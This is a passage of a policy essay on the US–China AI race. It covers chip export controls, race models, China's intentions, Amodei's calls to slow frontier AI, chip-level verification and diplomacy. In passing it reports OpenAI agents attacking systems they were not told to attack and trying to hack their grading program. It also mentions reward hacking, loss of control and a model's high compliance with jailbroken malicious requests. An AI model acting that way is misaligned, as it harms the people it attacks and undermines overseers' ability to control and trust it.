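| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, *T* |
| United States races | *T*, 0 | 1, 1 |

The result depends on *T*, the value of racing while the other country holds back. If *T* is 2, winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint, which is worth 3, perhaps because even the winner might lose control of its AI. Let *p* be the probability Washington assigns to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so Washington does better to hold back if *p* is above one half. Reassurance can therefore change Washington's decision if it raises *p*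 from, for example, 40 to 60 per cent.

If *T* is 4, racing is worth 3*p* + 1 to Washington, which is always more than the 3*p* it gets from holding back. Reassurance fails because Washington would want to race even if it were certain that China would hold back. To make restraint worthwhile, the countries would have to change the payoffs, for example through inspections. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too, the cheat gets 1 instead of 4. If the chance of this is *q*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q*. When *q* is above one third, that is less than the 3 each country gets if both hold back, so inspections can deter cheating without being perfect.

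Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, resembles the case where *T* is 2. People want to win such a race because they expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. But if it does, a country about to lose has a reason to attack first, and even the winner has reason to fear the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman add that so much power could also destroy the winner's democracy.

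Their argument works only if leaders believe it. A president who thinks loss of control is science fiction will see much more to gain from racing alone. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026).

Chip controls make racing less rewarding for China, which would have less compute, but they also make it harder for Beijing to believe that the United States is holding back.

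### Lead and hostility in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, offer a model for comparing these two effects. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

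A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the result is:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. If it lets the leader win, there is a 0.4 chance of a success worth 0.5 to the follower, which also comes to 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the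 leader win, so the leader can't be that careful without giving the follower a reason to overtake it.

Restriction may increase both the lead and the enmity:

| Effect of the restriction | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Lead grows by 50%, enmity by 20% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Both double | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Lead grows by 50%, enmity by 80% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

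In this model, restriction makes the leader safer if it widens the lead by a larger percentage than it increases hostility. Researchers can estimate a lead in months, but nobody has a comparable measure of hostility, so the model cannot settle the argument. It does show why evidence about chips alone is not enough.

The risk of disaster also depends on the number of competitors. In a model where enmity is at its maximum, capabilities range from 0 to 1, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Chip controls could reduce the danger by leaving fewer teams able to compete.

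Knowledge of rivals' progress can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if both teams know exactly who is ahead, because a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks. Inspectors who revealed each country's capabilities might therefore increase the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which would lower enmity.

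The lead in the formula is measured against the second-placed team, which may well be American. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that frontier companies in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic, slowing DeepSeek by a year does not reduce the pressure OpenAI puts on Anthropic. However, the US government can require both American companies to slow down by law, which it cannot do with DeepSeek. The model therefore supports chip controls more strongly if Washington also regulates its own companies.

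In this heavily simplified model, the race has a single winner and a single decisive moment, and every precaution slows developers down. In practice, some safety work also makes a product more useful, as when it stops an AI system from ignoring instructions.

### The dangers that critics see in a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the United States could lose a race with China, that the race could start a war, and that the winner might lose control of the AI.

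One argument against starting an arms race is that the United States might lose it. At most one country can win, and provoking a rival into racing may turn a comfortable lead into a close contest.

The argument about war is mostly that fear and mistakes could cause one. Military automation leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that is losing ground might automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could overestimate its chances. James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive, but this answers only part of the concern, because a government that wrongly expects a disarming strike may still attack first.

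Rendall and his co-authors consider loss of control the worst danger. Developers often train models by rewarding the behaviour they want, but a model can learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended. A race leaves less time to fix this, draws money and researchers away from safety, and encourages secrecy that prevents outsiders from spotting problems. It also makes the least cautious competitor more important, since a single careless developer could cause the disaster. Rendall and his co-authors do not call this outcome certain, and they quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI seeking power poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

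Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the narrative of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That narrative could come true even if it is false now, because China may start racing once it believes that the United States is. The Cairo Review describes an earlier shift in Washington, where general concern about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 became concern about China in particular.

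*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, attacks the claim that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri disputes its assumptions that a lead will last, that rules slow innovation and that speed makes a country more secure. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two per cent in 13 months, although that figure comes from early 2025 and is a poor guide to the gap today. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing legal uncertainty.

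Abiri's argument counts against deregulation more than against chip controls. A government can deny chips to China and still require safety tests at home, as Amodei wants. Chip controls and deregulation have become linked because opponents of regulation keep citing China. If politicians accept chip controls as part of a race and then drop safety rules to win it, the controls will have contributed to the danger, even though they didn't require dropping those rules.

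### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The critics' case depends heavily on whether China is already racing as hard as it can. If it is, American restraint can do little to prevent a race. Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They cite Chinese officials' public statements and the absence of the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.

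China's published policy mostly supports them. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, an ambitious goal that does not mention superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government. It sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, though he could say this without changing any policy.

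Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to "artificial superintelligence" in September 2025, months after the company committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to AI and cloud computing over three years. A government that lets its companies pursue superintelligence may end up in a race without deciding to join it.

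China's spending suggests a large AI effort, but one much smaller than America's. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese capital spending on AI would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, much of it from the government. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in the same year, some of it unrelated to AI. The comparison is weak evidence of China's aims, because a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips will spend less on them whatever its aims are.

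Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which makes more sense if it expects a contest that lasts decades. If it expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within two years, it would probably have taken every chip it could get.

The claim that China is not racing is therefore plausible for government policy, but weaker for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also does not cover secret programmes, which outsiders can learn very little about from public documents. China is certainly competing in AI, and the PLA is looking for military uses of it almost everywhere. But a country can want better drones, cheaper factories and a large share of the world market without running a crash programme to build superintelligence. If that describes China, there is still something to gain from reassuring it.

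### Whether a large lead leaves room for caution

Some people who fear losing control of AI conclude that the United States should try to get further ahead. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to spend extra months on safety at the critical time. He argued that it could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

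Amodei now makes a more cautious version of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack and had tried to hack the program grading their work. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

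In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws to put this into practice and announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. But he rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Chip controls are meant to reconcile these positions, since American companies can slow down for longer if China is further behind. Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls, including the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

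American developers' lead over Chinese developers is large enough for short delays but not for the ones that Amodei most wants. A six-week delay would use 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of six to 12 months, and a delay of a year or two would use all of it. Even if the lead grew to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, using it all for safety would leave American and Chinese developers level.

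Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any likely lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but go as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down. Chip controls are mainly a fallback in this plan, whereas Amodei's plan needs them from the start.

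The effect of a slowdown also depends on how a company carries it out. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research at the company continues. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve the next one. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they show that a delay in training may achieve little by itself.

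It is also unclear whether a leader will use its lead for safety. Anthropic's delay is some evidence that it will, although one reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had reached a natural break between training runs. But OpenAI's agents ran out of control while American companies were ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want, and has cited competitors as a reason not to regulate. Bauschard (2026) adds in *The Race to What?* that it is not obvious the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

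The argument for an American lead also rests on the assumption that Chinese developers would be more careless, which some evidence supports. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests made using a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. Late that year the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave DeepSeek and Z.ai a D for safety and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+.

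But the institute also gave a D to two American companies, xAI and Meta, so the differences within the United States were as large as those between the leading American and Chinese companies. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments in December 2024, though signing such commitments is much easier than keeping them. The grades and tests are also about a year old. They are a reason to worry about a careless winner of any nationality, and they support preferring some American companies more than they support preferring the United States as a whole.

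### How China has responded

China's clearest responses have been economic. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced new limits on chipmaking equipment and memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths, ten days after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries. The timing makes retaliation the obvious explanation, especially in the first case.

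On 16 October 2026 China went further by proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

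Like the abandoned American Diffusion Rule, the draft treats a model as something a government may need to keep in the country, but exempts published models. China put recommendation algorithms on a control list in 2020, though, two years before the broad American chip rules, so it would probably have developed such controls anyway. If the final rules discourage Chinese companies from publishing their best models, they will also weaken the critics' point about the lack of secrecy.

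These measures show that restriction provokes counter-restriction. They are weaker evidence of an arms race, in which China would respond by building more dangerous AI or building it with less care. The chip controls may have had that effect too, but economic retaliation does not prove it. China's drive to make its own chips is also ambiguous, because domestic chips would help Beijing in a race but would also protect ordinary companies from being cut off.

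### The risk over Taiwan

The danger of war is greatest over Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory and where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

Chip controls could raise the risk of a conflict over Taiwan by reducing what China would lose in one. If Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips freely, a blockade or invasion that stopped TSMC's factories would cut off their supply. With controls in place, most of the loss would fall on the United States and its allies. A Chinese leader who feared a permanent American lead might see an attack on Taiwan as a way to stop that lead from growing, since SMIC's factories on the mainland could keep making chips.

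Beijing would gain much less from capturing TSMC's factories than from halting their production. The factories depend on ASML's machines, foreign materials and thousands of skilled engineers, so Beijing could not expect to keep them running. China still relies on Taiwan for many ordinary chips, and war would endanger its trade with most of the rich world. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also decades older than modern AI. Chips are therefore probably a secondary motive, but they could affect the timing of an attack if Beijing believed that waiting would leave it permanently behind.

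There is also reason to doubt that either power would start a war over AI itself, since governments may not take superintelligence seriously until it exists, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres would be extremely dangerous. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly.

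### Selling chips in exchange for limits

The United States and its allies could sell chips to countries that accept limits, rather than simply withholding them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. An international agency would certify that a country regulates its frontier developers properly. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

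AI chips are easier to control than nuclear materials in one respect, because fewer companies make them. Belfield notes that between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. A control system could start by recording every advanced chip's serial number in a registry, and then add random audits.

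For China, however, the offer becomes less attractive as Chinese chips improve. China already limits imports of the H200, so it may not accept foreign inspectors in order to buy more. Washington has also given up some of its bargaining power by approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips in return for a share of the revenue, without asking China to limit how it trains frontier models. The bargain may be more useful with countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which badly want American chips and cannot make their own.

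### What inspectors could check

Any deal on limits needs a way to catch cheating. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods of checking how people use AI chips, from already available to only an idea. The methods a treaty would need most are the least developed.

Some simple checks would work now. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster, because 100,000 H100s drawing 700 watts each need 70 megawatts before cooling. Infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But power use doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or forecasting the weather.

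Software that analyses patterns of power and network use can do better. One system identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though the computers' owners were not trying to hide anything. Even at that accuracy, false alarms would be common. If inspectors screened 10,000 jobs, of which 100 broke the rules, and the software correctly classified 95 per cent of both violations and innocent jobs, it would flag 95 violations and 495 innocent jobs.

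A meter inside the chip would be harder to fool. One proposal would put 10,000 security blocks on each chip, and the chip would stop working once its owner had used up an authorised amount of computation. Each block would need 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The main obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips had the feature. If work began in 2026, that point would come between about 2031 and 2034. By then China may be making many more of its own chips, and would have to agree to put the meters in them.

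Ansari argues that these checks do not have to stop all tampering, as long as inspectors can detect it. International nuclear inspections work on the same principle. The argument also fits the example of the two racing countries, where a one-in-three chance of detection was enough to deter cheating. But detection must come early, because if AI progress is very fast, a country that hides its cheating for six months may already have what it wanted.

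Limits on compute would also weaken over time, because better methods may eventually let developers reach dangerous levels of capability on hardware that no treaty covers. Verification is therefore more likely to delay the danger for years than to prevent it permanently.

### US–China talks and shared safety research

The two governments have started with much less demanding steps. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to open a channel for reporting AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round planned for November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

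The announcements set no limits on what either country may build, but the incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without being told to, as OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation. But the channel helps only if both sides answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

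Amodei wants Washington to pursue talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". Washington did both with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. CoCom was still restricting computer sales to the Soviet bloc in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy their medium-range missiles. The treaty included inspections on each other's territory, which Moscow had resisted for decades. Export controls therefore need not prevent an arms-control agreement, though this precedent does not show that they help to produce one.

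The countries could also share safety research without waiting for a treaty. No government benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. Rendall and colleagues give the example of the United States, which shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing a method for controlling AI would require little trust, because each country could test it at home. The main difficulty is that some safety methods also make models more useful, so officials would have to decide case by case what to share.

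### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

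Rules requiring drones to wait for a human decision before attacking could address a danger that chip controls do little to reduce, since drones like Russia's V2U run on cheap computers. The rules would be very hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. They might still affect how armies write their orders and train their soldiers. They would also give other governments a standard for criticising violations, but they would not limit the training of frontier models.

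The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a separate UN process on verifying frontier AI. The process would draw on decades of arms-control experience and give a central role to the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. Including those countries would make the result more legitimate than a deal between rich democracies. But the UN took 13 years to agree to start writing rules for weapons that armies can already see and test. A deal between Washington and Beijing would have to come first on the timetable that Amodei and Lifland fear.
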